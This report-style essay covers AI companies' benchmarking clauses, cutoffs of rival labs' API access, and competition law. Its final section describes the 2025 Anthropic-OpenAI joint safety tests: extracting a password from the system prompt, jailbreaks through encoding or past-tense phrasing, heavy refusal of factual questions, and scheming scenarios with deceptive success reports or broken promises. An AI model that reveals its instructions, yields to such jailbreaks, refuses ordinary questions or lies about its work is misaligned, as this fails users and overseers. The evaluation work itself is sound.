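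The second condition is aimed at rivals with DeWitt clauses. Small Datum's *Copyleft vs the DeWitt Clause* (2020), a blog post prompted by a benchmarking dispute between AWS and Microsoft, compares it to copyleft, the rule in some open-source licences that anyone who distributes a modified program must do so on the same terms. A database company that benchmarks AWS would give up its own protection against benchmarking by AWS. The blogger, who is not a lawyer, wasn't sure this would work. One possible obstacle is that AWS would normally have to accept the rival's terms to get its product, and those terms may include a clause meant to override every earlier agreement.

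The permission has gaps. The AWS customer agreement forbids public statements about a customer's use of the services, although the service terms prevail where the two conflict, so clause 1.8 should still apply. For previews of unreleased services, AWS treats a customer's observations about performance as AWS's confidential information. AWS also restricts competing uses of a few AI features. For example, customers may not use AWS Entity Resolution, which matches records that refer to the same person or thing, to "develop or improve a similar or competing product or service". A rival may apparently benchmark that service and publish the score, but may not use what it learns to improve its own product.

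Google Cloud's version has been stricter. *DeWitt Clause*, a user's undated post on a Google forum, quotes terms under which customers may run tests but may publish the results only with "Google's prior written consent". They must also give Google what it needs to repeat the tests and let it test their publicly available products in return. Even running a test "on behalf of a hyperscale public cloud provider", such as Amazon or Microsoft, requires consent. The consent requirement makes this a DeWitt clause with reciprocity added. Google Cloud changed its benchmarking terms in November 2022 and August 2023 and "clarified" customers' testing rights on 22 December 2025, so the wording in the post may be out of date.

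### Do the terms cover resold AI models?

The AWS clause probably covers Amazon's own Nova models but not the models that AWS resells. Clause 1.8 applies to "the Services", and the customer agreement specifies that "Services do not include Third-Party Content". The service terms classify other companies' models on Bedrock, the AWS platform for running AI models, as "Third-Party Content", and customers who use them accept separate terms. Someone who timed how quickly Bedrock returns Claude's answers could perhaps still rely on clause 1.8, because the test would measure Amazon's service, but someone who scored the answers probably could not.

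AWS also sells Claude Platform on AWS, a separate product whose customers must accept Anthropic's commercial terms and Usage Policy. A rival lab therefore gains no extra right to test Claude by buying it from Amazon.

Google's position is less clear. It added a section on third-party models to its terms in February 2024, which suggests that it also treats them separately, but its own Gemini models are presumably among its services. If the wording in the forum post still applies, a lab that tests Gemini through Google Cloud needs permission before it publishes a score, and Amazon, which trains rival models, needs permission even to run the test.

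### Two labs test each other

Suppose two AI developers, Alder and Birch, both put the AWS clause in their API contracts. Alder buys access to Birch's model and gives it 400 programming tasks and 200 harmful requests. Alder then reports that its own model solves 70% of the tasks and Birch's solves 55%, and that Birch's model gives real help with 12 of the harmful requests.

Alder has to publish the tasks, the scoring method, the model version and the settings. Birch repeats the programming test and notices that Alder stopped each attempt early. With more time, Birch's model solves 68% of the tasks. Birch publishes that figure, then tries the same 200 harmful requests on Alder's model, which helps with 30 of them, a number Alder had left out of its report. Alder can't use a ban on benchmarks to block publication, because it gave up that right when it tested Birch's model. Both labs have a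 reason to look for each other's faults and can check each other's work.

The first difficulty is the duty to disclose everything. If Alder publishes its 400 tasks, other developers may train on them, deliberately or not, which would make the benchmark lose its value. Publishing the harmful requests would be worse if they included a working jailbreak. An AI version of the clause would have to let testers share sensitive material privately with the other developer, or withhold it until that developer fixes the problem.

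Birch's contract could also allow benchmarks but prohibit jailbreaks, and Birch would not have to keep Alder's account open. AWS can end any customer's contract with 30 days' notice, and clause 1.8 makes no exception for customers who have published an embarrassing result.

Competing-use clauses would also remain a problem. The AWS wording sets aside a customer's restrictions "on Benchmarks", and a ban on using a model to build a competing product isn't obviously such a restriction. If Birch used its scores to decide what to fix in its own model, Alder could still accuse it of a breach. Yet much of the benefit DeWitt claims for his benchmark comes from such fixes.

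Independent evaluators would find the bargain easier to accept. The second condition would require nothing of a university, because it has no model for Birch to test in return.

### Where the comparison with databases fails

A database benchmark mostly produces timings, which nobody can use to build a faster database. The rows it returns are data the tester supplied. An AI benchmark produces scores, but it also gives the tester the model's answers, which can be used to train another model. Alder's test gives it 400 attempts at programming tasks and a record of which ones worked. Birch therefore has a reason to worry about the test itself, not just about publication as Oracle did.

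The reciprocal clause does not address training on test answers, because it did not need to when it was written. If two AI labs test each other's models heavily under such a clause, each collects a growing store of the other's answers with full permission. If they publish those answers so that others can check the scoring, any third developer can train on them too.

The clause could require testers to publish the tasks and settings but not the answers. But readers sometimes need the answers to catch a bad score, such as the GPT-5.4 score that METR's reviewers corrected. Alder could instead show the answers only to Birch and promise not to train on them, though Birch couldn't check what Alder did with its copies.

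Birch can at least count requests. Four hundred answers are few compared with the millions in Anthropic's distillation complaint, so a cap on volume would allow ordinary benchmarks while limiting how much a rival could copy. The cap would restrict red teams more, because they may need thousands of attempts to find one failure.

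## Windsurf, June 2025: access withdrawn without an alleged breach

Competing-use and benchmark clauses matter only if a customer does something they forbid, but in June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of its direct supply of Claude to Windsurf without accusing it of breaking any rule. Windsurf was a start-up whose code editor included an AI agent that wrote and changed software. Its users could choose among models from several developers, and Claude was one of the most popular.

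### From OpenAI's bid to Claude's return

In April 2025 OpenAI reportedly offered about $3 billion for Windsurf. Despite its headline, Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025) notes that nobody had confirmed a sale when Anthropic withdrew access, and that Windsurf was still independent as far as the public knew.

Windsurf did not get direct access to Claude 4 when Anthropic released it in May. Tech.az reports that other coding tools, including Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot, had direct access from the start. Windsurf's users could use the new models only with their own API keys, which meant opening an account with Anthropic and paying it separately.

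Anthropic then told Windsurf that it would also cut nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for the older models Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking. Windsurf had less than a week's notice, according to its announcement at the time, *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), now on the website of its later owner, Cognition. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, made the news public on 3 June.

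Windsurf could still buy some Claude capacity from other companies that host the models, but not enough to meet demand. It removed the three models from its free plan and from trials of its paid plan, but let those users connect their own API keys. Paying customers kept the models but might face shortages. Windsurf also cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter to encourage users to switch from Claude.

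Money was apparently not the reason Anthropic limited Windsurf's access, since Mohan wrote that the company had "wanted to pay them for the full capacity", as TechCrunch reported in *Windsurf says Anthropic is limiting its direct access to Claude AI models*. An Anthropic spokesperson pointed to the remaining ways to access Claude, which The American Bazaar lists as users' own keys, Anthropic's API and its partners' products.

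Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, said at a TechCrunch event on 5 June that Anthropic had cut Windsurf's access largely because of the reports about OpenAI. He said "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" (Zeff, 2025, *Anthropic co-founder on cutting access to Windsurf*). He also said that computing capacity was short. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) adds that Anthropic was expanding its capacity with new infrastructure from Amazon.

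OpenAI never bought Windsurf. *Cognition acquires Windsurf after failed OpenAI deal, key execs join Google* (2025), an Investing.com report, attributes the deal's collapse to concerns that Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, might get access to Windsurf's technology. On 11 July Google confirmed that it had hired Mohan and other senior staff. It also licensed Windsurf's technology for $2.3 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coding assistant startup Cognition acquires rival Windsurf* (2025), though other reports say $2.4 billion.

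Three days later Cognition, the maker of Devin, agreed to buy the rest of the company for an undisclosed sum. VentureBeat reported that Windsurf's new chief executive, Jeff Wang, announced "we're friends with Anthropic again". By 16 July all paying users had direct access to Claude Sonnet 4, which Windsurf had not been able to offer them even before the cutoff. Free users still needed their own API keys.

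Anthropic restored access about six weeks after Mohan's post and two days after the sale to Cognition. Its supply of chips can't have changed much in those two days, so Windsurf's expected owner was probably the main reason for the cutoff, as Kaplan had said. The shortage may still have mattered, since a company with spare capacity has less reason to turn down a paying customer.

*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) suggests another motive, which is that Windsurf competed with Anthropic's own coding agent, Claude Code. Cursor and GitHub Copilot also competed with Claude Code but had direct access to Claude 4 throughout, so competition alone can't explain why Anthropic singled out Windsurf.

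### What the cutoff meant for testing

A promise by Anthropic never to suspend accounts over good-faith safety testing would not have prevented the cutoff, because Anthropic was not punishing Windsurf. The 30 days' notice in Anthropic's current standard terms might have helped, but those terms date from two weeks after the cutoff, and Windsurf may have negotiated its own.

Customers lost out. One of them, the software founder Ronald Mannak, switched to Cursor to use Claude 4 more easily. TechTalks' *Windsurf navigates AI's model-application war with Devin, renewed Anthropic pact* (2025) reports that a Windsurf executive, Akshat Agarwal, later called the return of Claude its users' most frequent request but said usage had not dropped significantly. Windsurf had an interest in saying this, but the claim about usage is believable because users could still choose other models or use their own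 API keys.

No safety test is known to have stopped because of the cutoff. Anyone who wanted to test Claude itself could open an account with Anthropic. Comparing coding tools as ordinary users get them would have been harder, because the free version of Windsurf no longer included the same models.

Anthropic's stated reason creates a risk for testers. If a report that OpenAI may buy a company is enough to end that company's access, a testing firm that a rival lab wants to acquire could also lose access, even if it has followed every rule. Using an intermediary doesn't remove the risk. Ramzanali and Rajan describe a later case in which Anthropic blocked xAI from using Claude through Cursor, while Cursor remained a customer.

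### Refusal to deal in US law

A company in the United States can normally choose its customers. It may refuse to deal with a rival as long as it decides alone, according to *The Antitrust Duty to Deal in the Age of Big Tech* (2022), a Yale Law Journal article. If several AI developers agreed among themselves to cut off OpenAI, they would face the much stricter rules on agreements between competitors.

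A monopolist has somewhat less freedom. According to public guidance from the FTC, a federal competition regulator, even a monopolist generally has no duty to deal with competitors. But it needs a legitimate business reason to refuse a competitor something it sells to others, or to stop dealing with a competitor it has already dealt with. Both situations roughly match Windsurf's, if Anthropic counts as a monopolist and Windsurf as its competitor in coding tools.

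The leading case is *Aspen Skiing*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1985. A company that owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen ended a joint lift pass with the owner of the fourth, then refused to sell that owner its tickets even at full price. The Court upheld the verdict against the larger company. A company that refuses a rival's full-price offer may be accepting a loss now to weaken the rival and earn more later. Windsurf offered to pay for full capacity, so the cutoff raises the same suspicion.

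The Supreme Court later described *Aspen Skiing*, in *Trinko*, as at or near the outer limit of the law. Some defendants have since argued that claims like the one in *Aspen Skiing* can no longer succeed. *Antitrust for the AI Era* (Kanter, 2026) points to the 2020 *Viamedia* decision, in which a court rejected that argument from the cable company Comcast. The court compared the facts with those of *Aspen Skiing*, starting with the long business relationship that had produced a joint offering.

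Windsurf would probably have failed earlier, because it would first have had to show that Anthropic had monopoly power. Ramzanali and Rajan cite estimates by the investment firm Menlo Ventures, an Anthropic shareholder, that Anthropic took 40% of spending on model APIs in 2025, ahead of OpenAI with 27% and Google with 21%. US courts rarely find a monopoly in a company with less than half the market. A lawyer could argue for a narrower market, such as models for coding, in which Anthropic's share might be higher. In that case, the shortage of computing capacity would be a better defence than Kaplan's remark about OpenAI, which is close to an admission that Anthropic wanted to avoid helping a competitor.

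### The EU's two tests

EU law forbids dominant companies from abusing their position. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102 of the Treaty* (2026), a market share of 50% or more over a sustained period is normally enough to show dominance, and dominance is generally unlikely below 40%. Anthropic's estimated share is 40%.

The Commission also gives less weight to high shares in fast-growing markets with short innovation cycles, where a lead may not last. That seems true here, since OpenAI's share of API spending fell from half at the end of 2023 to 27% in 2025. But the Commission may find a company dominant even with a share below 40% if customers depend on it or its competitors face serious capacity limits. Other AI developers are also short of chips, so a customer that loses one supplier may not be able to buy as much as it needs from another.

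The test for a dominant company depends on why it built what it refuses to share. If the company built it only for its own use, a rival has to show that it can't compete without access and that the refusal could eliminate all effective competition from the rival. Few complaints would meet this test, since even an inferior substitute normally defeats the claim.

The test is easier to meet if the company built its product for others to use, because the rival need not show that access is indispensable. The rival need only show that the refusal departs from normal competition and is capable of driving competitors out or holding them back, unless the company has an objective justification. The EU's Court of Justice drew this distinction in February 2025 in a case about Google's Android Auto, the system that puts phone apps on a car's screen. Google refused to admit an app from the energy company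 Enel for finding and booking charging stations. Clifford Chance (2025) notes that Google Maps did not yet have that function but could add it later.

Anthropic built its API for outside customers, so the easier test would apply to Claude. The Windsurf case resembles one of the Commission's examples of a possible abuse, in which a dominant company disrupts supplies to an existing customer that competes with it further down the chain, even though the customer's orders are ordinary. But Anthropic's dominance is in doubt, and it is hard to show that the cutoff could have shut Windsurf out of the market, because Windsurf could offer Gemini and other models and, by its own account, lost little usage.

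### The WhatsApp order

Meta's treatment of rival AI assistants on WhatsApp is the closest recent example. WhatsApp has an API that lets businesses exchange messages with customers, and companies such as OpenAI used it to offer their assistants inside the app. On 15 October 2025 Meta announced a ban on general-purpose assistants other than its own, Meta AI, which took effect on 15 January 2026. In March Meta readmitted the others for a fee, which the Commission considered so high that it amounted to the same ban.

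On 9 June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp on the old terms within five working days (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). The decision is provisional, so the Commission had to find only that Meta was breaking the law "at first sight" and that competition urgently needed protection from serious and irreparable harm. Meta risks a fine of up to 10% of its annual turnover if it disobeys. The order lasts until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest (Ribera, *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, 2026).

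Meta argued that the assistants did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified keeping them out, and that the fee had restored meaningful access. The Commission rejected all three arguments, as MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports. Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to its lawyers, Slaughter and May.

As with Windsurf, a company had opened an API to outsiders and then shut out firms that competed with one of its own products. Meta had much more market power than Anthropic, though. The Commission preliminarily found that WhatsApp had dominated consumer messaging in Europe since at least January 2023, and a rival assistant can't reach WhatsApp's users inside the app without Meta's permission. A coding tool that loses Claude can still offer another model. Anthropic would also have a better argument about capacity,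 because it runs the model for every answer, while the outside assistants on WhatsApp do that work on their own computers.

The order also concerns distribution rather than testing. The assistants' makers wanted to reach customers through WhatsApp, and none asked to examine Meta AI. Competition law does not obviously cover a request to examine a rival's model. Shutting out a university or a nonprofit evaluator does not remove a competitor, even if that is bad for safety. A rival lab does compete, but it would have to show that being unable to test one model holds back its own business. That would be difficult for a lab that can train and sell a model without ever testing Claude.

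Even a tester with a good case might get its access back too late. The WhatsApp order came nearly five months after the ban took effect, and the Commission treats such orders as exceptional and had last made one in 2019. The Windsurf cutoff lasted about six weeks, and a pre-release evaluation often has to finish in less time.

Ramzanali and Rajan propose that Congress pass a neutrality rule that would apply without proof of a monopoly. It would bar developers that sell API access from unreasonably discriminating among similar customers in access, price, speed or quality, with exceptions for matters such as security risks and unlawful use. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Net Neutrality for AI*, a shorter version of the proposal, concludes that the rule would have prevented the Windsurf cutoff. The rule might also help a rival lab keep an ordinary paid account for testing, if a regulator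 agreed that the lab was similar to other customers. But a developer without enough chips for everyone would still have to ration access, and the rule as they describe it does not include a right to jailbreak a model or publish the results.

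## OpenAI, summer 2025: access to Claude revoked for breach of terms

Two months after cutting off Windsurf, Anthropic cut off OpenAI for an alleged breach of contract, an accusation it never made against Windsurf. WIRED first reported the cutoff on 1 August 2025, shortly before OpenAI launched GPT-5. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, OpenAI reportedly wanted GPT-5 to beat its rivals at programming, where Claude Code had been ahead.

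### The tests and the coding

WIRED's sources said OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools through the API, which let it compare Claude with its own models systematically instead of typing prompts into a chat window. They said it compared the models' coding and creative writing, and tested responses to prompts about child sexual abuse material, self-harm and defamation. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic pulls OpenAI’s access to Claude* points out that such tests could help OpenAI understand how its own model and safeguards behaved under similar conditions.

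Anthropic objected to OpenAI's use of Claude Code. Christopher Nulty, an Anthropic spokesperson, told WIRED that OpenAI's technical staff "were also using our coding tools" before the launch of GPT-5, and called this "a direct violation of our terms of service".

Sam McAllister of Anthropic gave a slightly different account on social media, replying to an OpenAI employee who had mocked the decision. *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025) reproduces the exchange. McAllister wrote that Anthropic had acted because OpenAI violated the API terms and its technical staff used Claude Code heavily. Heavy use is not a breach in itself. It may have mattered because Anthropic was short of computing capacity that summer, or McAllister may only have meant that more than a few OpenAI engineers were trying out a competitor's product.

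Anthropic's public complaint was about coding, but later accounts tend to merge the coding with the testing. VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third party harnesses*, published in January 2026, describes the benchmarking as the practice that Anthropic flagged as a violation. The State of AI, an industry site, also attributes the revocation to benchmarking. Both accounts conflict with Anthropic's public statements. Nulty promised that OpenAI would keep API access for "benchmarking and safety evaluations", and McAllister made the same promise and added, "That's important to us." Anthropic may still have had private worries about the tests.

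It is less clear why a complaint about Claude Code led Anthropic to close the API. Customers can run Claude Code through an API account or a flat-rate subscription. Closing OpenAI's API account would have stopped both the coding and the tests if its engineers ran Claude Code through that account, but only the tests if they had their own subscriptions. McAllister's reference to the API terms makes it more likely that the engineers used the company's account.

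### Which activities broke the contract?

Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to build a competing product, so the answer depends on what OpenAI was using it for.

OpenAI's use of Claude for coding is the most plausible breach. An engineer who had Claude Code write software for training GPT-5 or running ChatGPT was using Anthropic's product to build a competitor. Writing software unrelated to AI would be different, but OpenAI's technical staff were presumably working on its AI products just before a major launch. Neither company disclosed what the engineers used Claude Code to write.

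OpenAI did not clearly deny the charge. Crouse (2025), in *Claude API Controversy*, summarises its position as that it used the API to benchmark progress, not to work on its own code. The statement Crouse quotes from Hannah Wong, OpenAI's chief communications officer, doesn't fully support that summary. Wong defends testing but doesn't mention Claude Code.

The coding and writing comparisons are harder to judge. OpenAI could have wanted the scores only to see how Claude performed, and scoring a rival model does not in itself build a product. But Wong described the purpose as "to benchmark progress and improve safety". The progress was presumably OpenAI's own, and a lab that measures its progress shortly before a launch usually wants to know what still needs work. Read literally, her defence comes close to describing a use the clause forbids. If OpenAI changed GPT-5 because Claude had done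 better on a set of programming tasks, Anthropic could argue that the test had helped to build a competing product.

The safety prompts are the least plausible breach. OpenAI may have learned that Claude refused some requests that its own model answered, and then corrected its model. Under a strict reading of the terms, even that could count as building a competitor, since a safer chatbot is a better product. Anthropic would have been foolish to insist on that reading, and its promise to allow safety evaluations suggests that it did not want to. Using jailbreaks might have broken a different rule, but the published accounts mention only safety prompts, and Anthropic did not allege that anyone had bypassed Claude's safeguards.

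The Decoder also mentions the ban on reverse engineering. Sending prompts and scoring the answers isn't reverse engineering. Taking Claude Code apart to copy its design would come closer, but Anthropic did not publicly accuse OpenAI of doing that, or of training a model on Claude's answers, which would have been the clearest breach.

### Each company's best argument

Anthropic could fairly say that OpenAI had agreed to a clear rule and imposed a similar one on its own customers. McAllister's post included images of both companies' clauses to show this. Anthropic's limit was also sensible, at least as it described it publicly, because a rival could still benchmark Claude and test its safety but could not use it for its own engineering work. Claude Code was one of Anthropic's main advantages over OpenAI, and OpenAI's engineers were apparently using it while they finished a model meant to remove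 that advantage.

OpenAI had a weak defense of its coding use but a good objection to Anthropic's remedy. Anthropic could have told OpenAI to stop using Claude Code and left a separate account open for tests. Instead, it closed the access that the testers relied on while promising that testing could continue. A limited block would have been consistent with Anthropic's own contract, which provides for restoring access once a customer has fixed the problem. Anthropic may have offered such a block privately.

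Wong also called the decision disappointing "considering our API remains available to them". This was a reasonable complaint about reciprocity, but it doesn't address whether OpenAI broke Anthropic's terms. OpenAI's terms would not have allowed Anthropic to develop Claude with GPT's outputs either, and Anthropic's access to the API does not show that its engineers were doing so.

### Was the practice "industry standard"?

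Wong told WIRED that it was "industry standard to evaluate other AI systems". Although Anthropic had just cut off OpenAI's access, Nulty conceded that access for benchmarking and safety evaluations was "standard practice across the industry". Anthropic has also tested rival models itself, including when it defended Fable 5 in 2026.

Launch announcements are weaker evidence of this practice than they may seem. Developers like to announce that a new model has the best scores, and *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports record scores on a variety of third-party benchmarks for Anthropic's latest launch. A developer needs its rivals' scores to know that it has set a record, but it can copy them from the rivals' own announcements or a public ranking instead of running their models.

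Scores copied from a rival's published results cost little and require no account, but they are less reliable than running a test. Two developers may report scores that look comparable even though they gave their models different time limits, tools or instructions. A developer that runs every model itself can use the same settings for all of them. It can also use private tasks that have no published scores, which is probably the main reason OpenAI connected Claude to its internal tools. Running the models directly matters even more for safety tests, since a developer has little reason to publicize how often its model gives harmful answers.

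The "industry standard" defence does not cover OpenAI's use of Claude for coding. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that AI labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, commonly bar other labs from using their models. It also questions why a leading lab would rely on a rival for its daily work, and the obvious answer is that the rival's tool may be better.

Engineers at competing companies evidently use such tools anyway. *Meta and Microsoft want to stop their employees using Claude* (Hale, October 2026) reported that both companies, which also develop their own models, wanted to rely less on outside AI. The pressure to stop came from the employers, not Anthropic, which suggests that Anthropic had either approved this use or chosen not to object. A rule that a supplier applies to some competitors and not others is hard for customers to plan around, even when the wording is clear.

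### What happened to the testing access

Nulty's promise included no date or terms. The Decoder reports that Anthropic did not clarify whether OpenAI would still qualify for testing access, which is odd because Nulty had named OpenAI in the promise. Anthropic may have decided on the principle but not yet worked out how to apply it.

It is not publicly known whether OpenAI regained its testing access, and if so, when and with what limits, or whether the cutoff delayed a safety test. Tom's Guide guessed that OpenAI had already finished its early comparisons and that the loss would hardly affect GPT-5. The guess is plausible so close to a launch, but it concerns only one release, and tests of later Claude models would have needed access after August. The two labs also tested each other's models by agreement that summer, but we can't infer from that what happened to OpenAI's ordinary account.

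A spokesperson's promise would also have been an uncertain basis for further tests, because Anthropic's written terms override informal assurances, though OpenAI could have argued that Nulty had expressly approved the tests. A cautious lawyer at OpenAI would have wanted a letter that specified which accounts could run tests, how many requests they could send and whether OpenAI could use the results to fix its own models. The last point matters most, because Anthropic promised access for "benchmarking" without saying what a rival may do with the results.

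### Other cutoffs in 2026

Technology companies were cutting off competitors long before chatbots, and AI developers have since done it to one another several times. The American Bazaar reports that Facebook cut off Vine, a video app owned by Twitter, and that in 2025 Salesforce restricted rivals' access to some data from Slack, its workplace chat service.

In January 2026, staff at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, found that Claude had stopped responding in the code editor Cursor. According to VentureBeat, the journalist Kylie Robison obtained a memo in which xAI co-founder Tony Wu told staff that Cursor had described the block as a new Anthropic policy towards "all its major competitors". This evidence is third-hand, since Wu was repeating Cursor's account of Anthropic's policy. If this is accurate, Anthropic had gone from cutting off one rival for a breach of terms to blocking all major rivals,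 at least as users of coding tools. The memo did not mention an exception for testing.

Wu expected the cutoff to reduce productivity but also to push xAI to build its own coding product, according to Sherwood News' *Anthropic cuts off xAI’s access to its models for coding*. Anthropic's clause is supposed to keep customers from building competitors, but enforcing it gave xAI another reason to build one.

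The block may not have been very effective either. WinBuzzer's *xAI Reportedly Used Workaround to Train Grok With Claude Output* (2026) reports allegations that xAI kept using Claude after January and trained Grok on its outputs, possibly through personal accounts and a coding service called Blackbox AI. If these unproven allegations are true, the cutoff mainly inconvenienced people using Claude openly through an ordinary work tool. Anthropic faced a similar problem with Chinese companies, which it bars because of where they are based. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* reports that firms including ByteDance allegedly got access through overseas subsidiaries, cloud services and disguised connections, and that Anthropic was closing their accounts.

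In the same week as the xAI block, Anthropic stopped outside coding tools such as OpenCode from posing as Claude Code to get its flat subscription price. VentureBeat treats this as separate from the xAI dispute, but it affects independent testers more. Anyone who wants to run Claude for hours inside their own software now has to pay the metered API price. One user estimated that a month of heavy Claude Code use could cost more than $1,000 through the API, compared with $200 for the top subscription. Anthropic's filters also banned some accounts by mistake, and the company had to reverse the bans.

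OpenAI, which had been disappointed to lose access to Claude in 2025, later planned a cutoff of its own. SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI in February 2026, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would follow its terms. It cited a contract that Twitter had broken under Musk, and Musk's admission under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. The contract with Cursor allowed OpenAI to cancel for a limited time after a change of owner.

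OpenAI handled this more considerately than Anthropic had handled Windsurf. It gave Cursor 76 days' notice, the most the contract provided for, while Windsurf got less than a week. Cursor would keep existing models until the deadline but get no new ones, and users could connect their own API keys afterwards. OpenAI also had a stronger reason, because SpaceX already owned Cursor and xAI had already broken OpenAI's rules, whereas Anthropic's reason was a rumour about a possible buyer.

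By contrast, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown promised more computing capacity for Claude in Cursor, The State of AI reports. Anthropic had withdrawn Claude from Windsurf over a possible sale to a rival, but it was now increasing supply to Cursor, which already belonged to a rival, the maker of Grok. By then Anthropic was renting computing capacity from SpaceX, which gave it less reason to worry about running short and more reason to stay on good terms with SpaceX.

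OpenAI never carried out its plan. It extended the November deadline and announced a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). The editor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, now offers the whole GPT-6 family. OpenAI said the agreement includes stronger protections on how its models and their outputs can be used, and that technical progress by both companies had made the agreement possible. It did not explain what the protections or the progress involved.

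The agreement weakens the argument that a developer has to cut off a rival to prevent copying. OpenAI had said it could not trust SpaceX to obey its terms, but three months later it was selling SpaceX more models under stricter terms. A testing account would be a much smaller risk than a coding tool used by many developers, because it needs fewer requests and OpenAI could limit them. But SpaceX could offer OpenAI access to those developers in return. A lab that only wants to run safety tests has no customers to offer, and its results may embarrass the company that grants access.

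## The 2025 joint evaluation: OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models by agreement

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI let each other run safety tests on their models. Both companies published their results on 27 August, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests Reveal Their AI Models Helped Plan*. Anthropic's decision to revoke OpenAI's access to Claude became public on 1 August, after the testing but before the publication, so it probably didn't interrupt the work.

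The arrangement contrasted with Anthropic's public position. On 5 June, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Within weeks, Anthropic was allowing OpenAI's researchers to send Claude roughly 1,200 disguised requests for forbidden material.

### Models, access and safeguards

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which powered ChatGPT at the time. o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The Claude models can do this too, and OpenAI usually left the feature on.

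All six models were already public, so neither lab gave the other early access to an unreleased model. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic left out o3-pro. GPT-5 came out in early August, too late to be tested but before the labs published their results, which let OpenAI answer several of Anthropic's criticisms by pointing to improvements in the newer model.

OpenAI (2025) ran all its tests of Claude through a public API. Anthropic also used a developer API, according to ETCentric's *Anthropic and OpenAI Report Findings of Joint AI Safety Tests* (2025). But each lab relaxed some of the external safeguards on its models, a change an ordinary customer could not have requested. Such safeguards typically include filters, which can keep a tester from seeing how the model itself would answer. OpenAI did not list the safeguards that the labs relaxed. The models kept whatever caution they had learned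 in training, which the labs wanted to measure.

The labs also needed permission for their test prompts. Under the usual rules on jailbreaking, either lab could have lost its access for running the same tests from an ordinary account.

OpenAI described the arrangement only briefly. It did not disclose whether Anthropic could read or comment on its findings before publication, or what each lab could later do with the answers from the other's models. Anthropic presumably cared about how its models' answers would be used, since its terms forbid using them to train a competing model.

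### OpenAI's tests of Claude

The first group of tests covered the instruction hierarchy, the order of priority among a model's instructions. A company that builds an app on a model usually writes a hidden "system message", which the model should follow even if a user asks for something else. OpenAI put a password in the system message and tried to trick the model into revealing it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 got perfect scores. On a harder version with a secret phrase, the Claude models matched or slightly beat o3 and o4-mini. They also did best when a user tried over several turns to get the model to abandon its instructions.

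In one failed test, Opus 4 was playing a security system that should give no reply to anyone without the password. It recognised a request as a trick and correctly decided to return nothing, but then revealed the password by quoting the rule to explain its decision.

For the jailbreak tests, OpenAI took 60 questions that its policies prohibit and disguised each in about 20 ways, for example by translating or encoding it. An automatic grader scored how harmful the answers were. OpenAI then averaged the scores over the most harmful tenth of attempts, so a model that usually refused but occasionally gave dangerous help would still do badly.

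The Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. Their main weakness was harmful requests phrased in the past tense. Both refused many direct requests, but when the tester asked which tactics for promoting racism had worked "in the past", both supplied a list with a note about its educational value. The two OpenAI reasoning models resisted that prompt, although o4-mini answered a similar one about how restaurants used to fake their hygiene records.

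OpenAI's staff then read a large sample of the apparent failures and concluded that grading errors explained most of the gap. The grader recognised blunt refusals but often penalised models for steering the user towards something acceptable. In one case a landlord wanted a polite way to keep out babies, old people and people with disabilities. Opus 4 told him to apply the same lawful criteria to every applicant, but the grader marked this as a successful jailbreak. Such errors affected every model but were more common for Claude.

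Another test told the model to act as a maths tutor who guides students without giving them the answer. Sonnet 4 with reasoning off beat Opus 4 with reasoning on by a wide margin, which OpenAI found surprising. Sonnet and o3 both did well but failed on different prompts. Sonnet was better at resisting appeals to authority or sympathy, such as a message about a blind student, while o3 was better at resisting claims that the rules had changed halfway through the conversation.

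The companies' models differed most clearly in how often they declined to answer factual questions. OpenAI asked them about the lives of real people and gave them a quiz of short questions, and no model could search the web. The Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions. On the questions about people, o3 and o4-mini refused almost ten times less often. On those questions, o3 also gave more than twice as many fully correct answers, but it made up more.

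On the quiz, the ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same for o3 and the Claude models. Suppose two models are each right on half the questions they answer. Out of 100 questions, a model that answers 30 gets 15 right and 15 wrong, while one that answers 96 gets 48 of each. The second is more useful if the user checks the answers, but otherwise more dangerous. OpenAI treats a refusal as better than an error, but it still recommended that Anthropic pay attention to the refusals. Sonnet 4 declined 81% of the questions about music.

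The last group tested for scheming, meaning deceptive behaviour such as lying or deliberately underperforming. OpenAI and Apollo Research had designed 13 scenarios in which a model could reach its goal by doing something it shouldn't. In one, the model gets access to a powerful tool only by promising a supervisor not to use it. In another, it is given an impossible programming task and may falsely report success. OpenAI ran each scenario 100 times per model and recorded whether the model misbehaved and whether it then lied about it.

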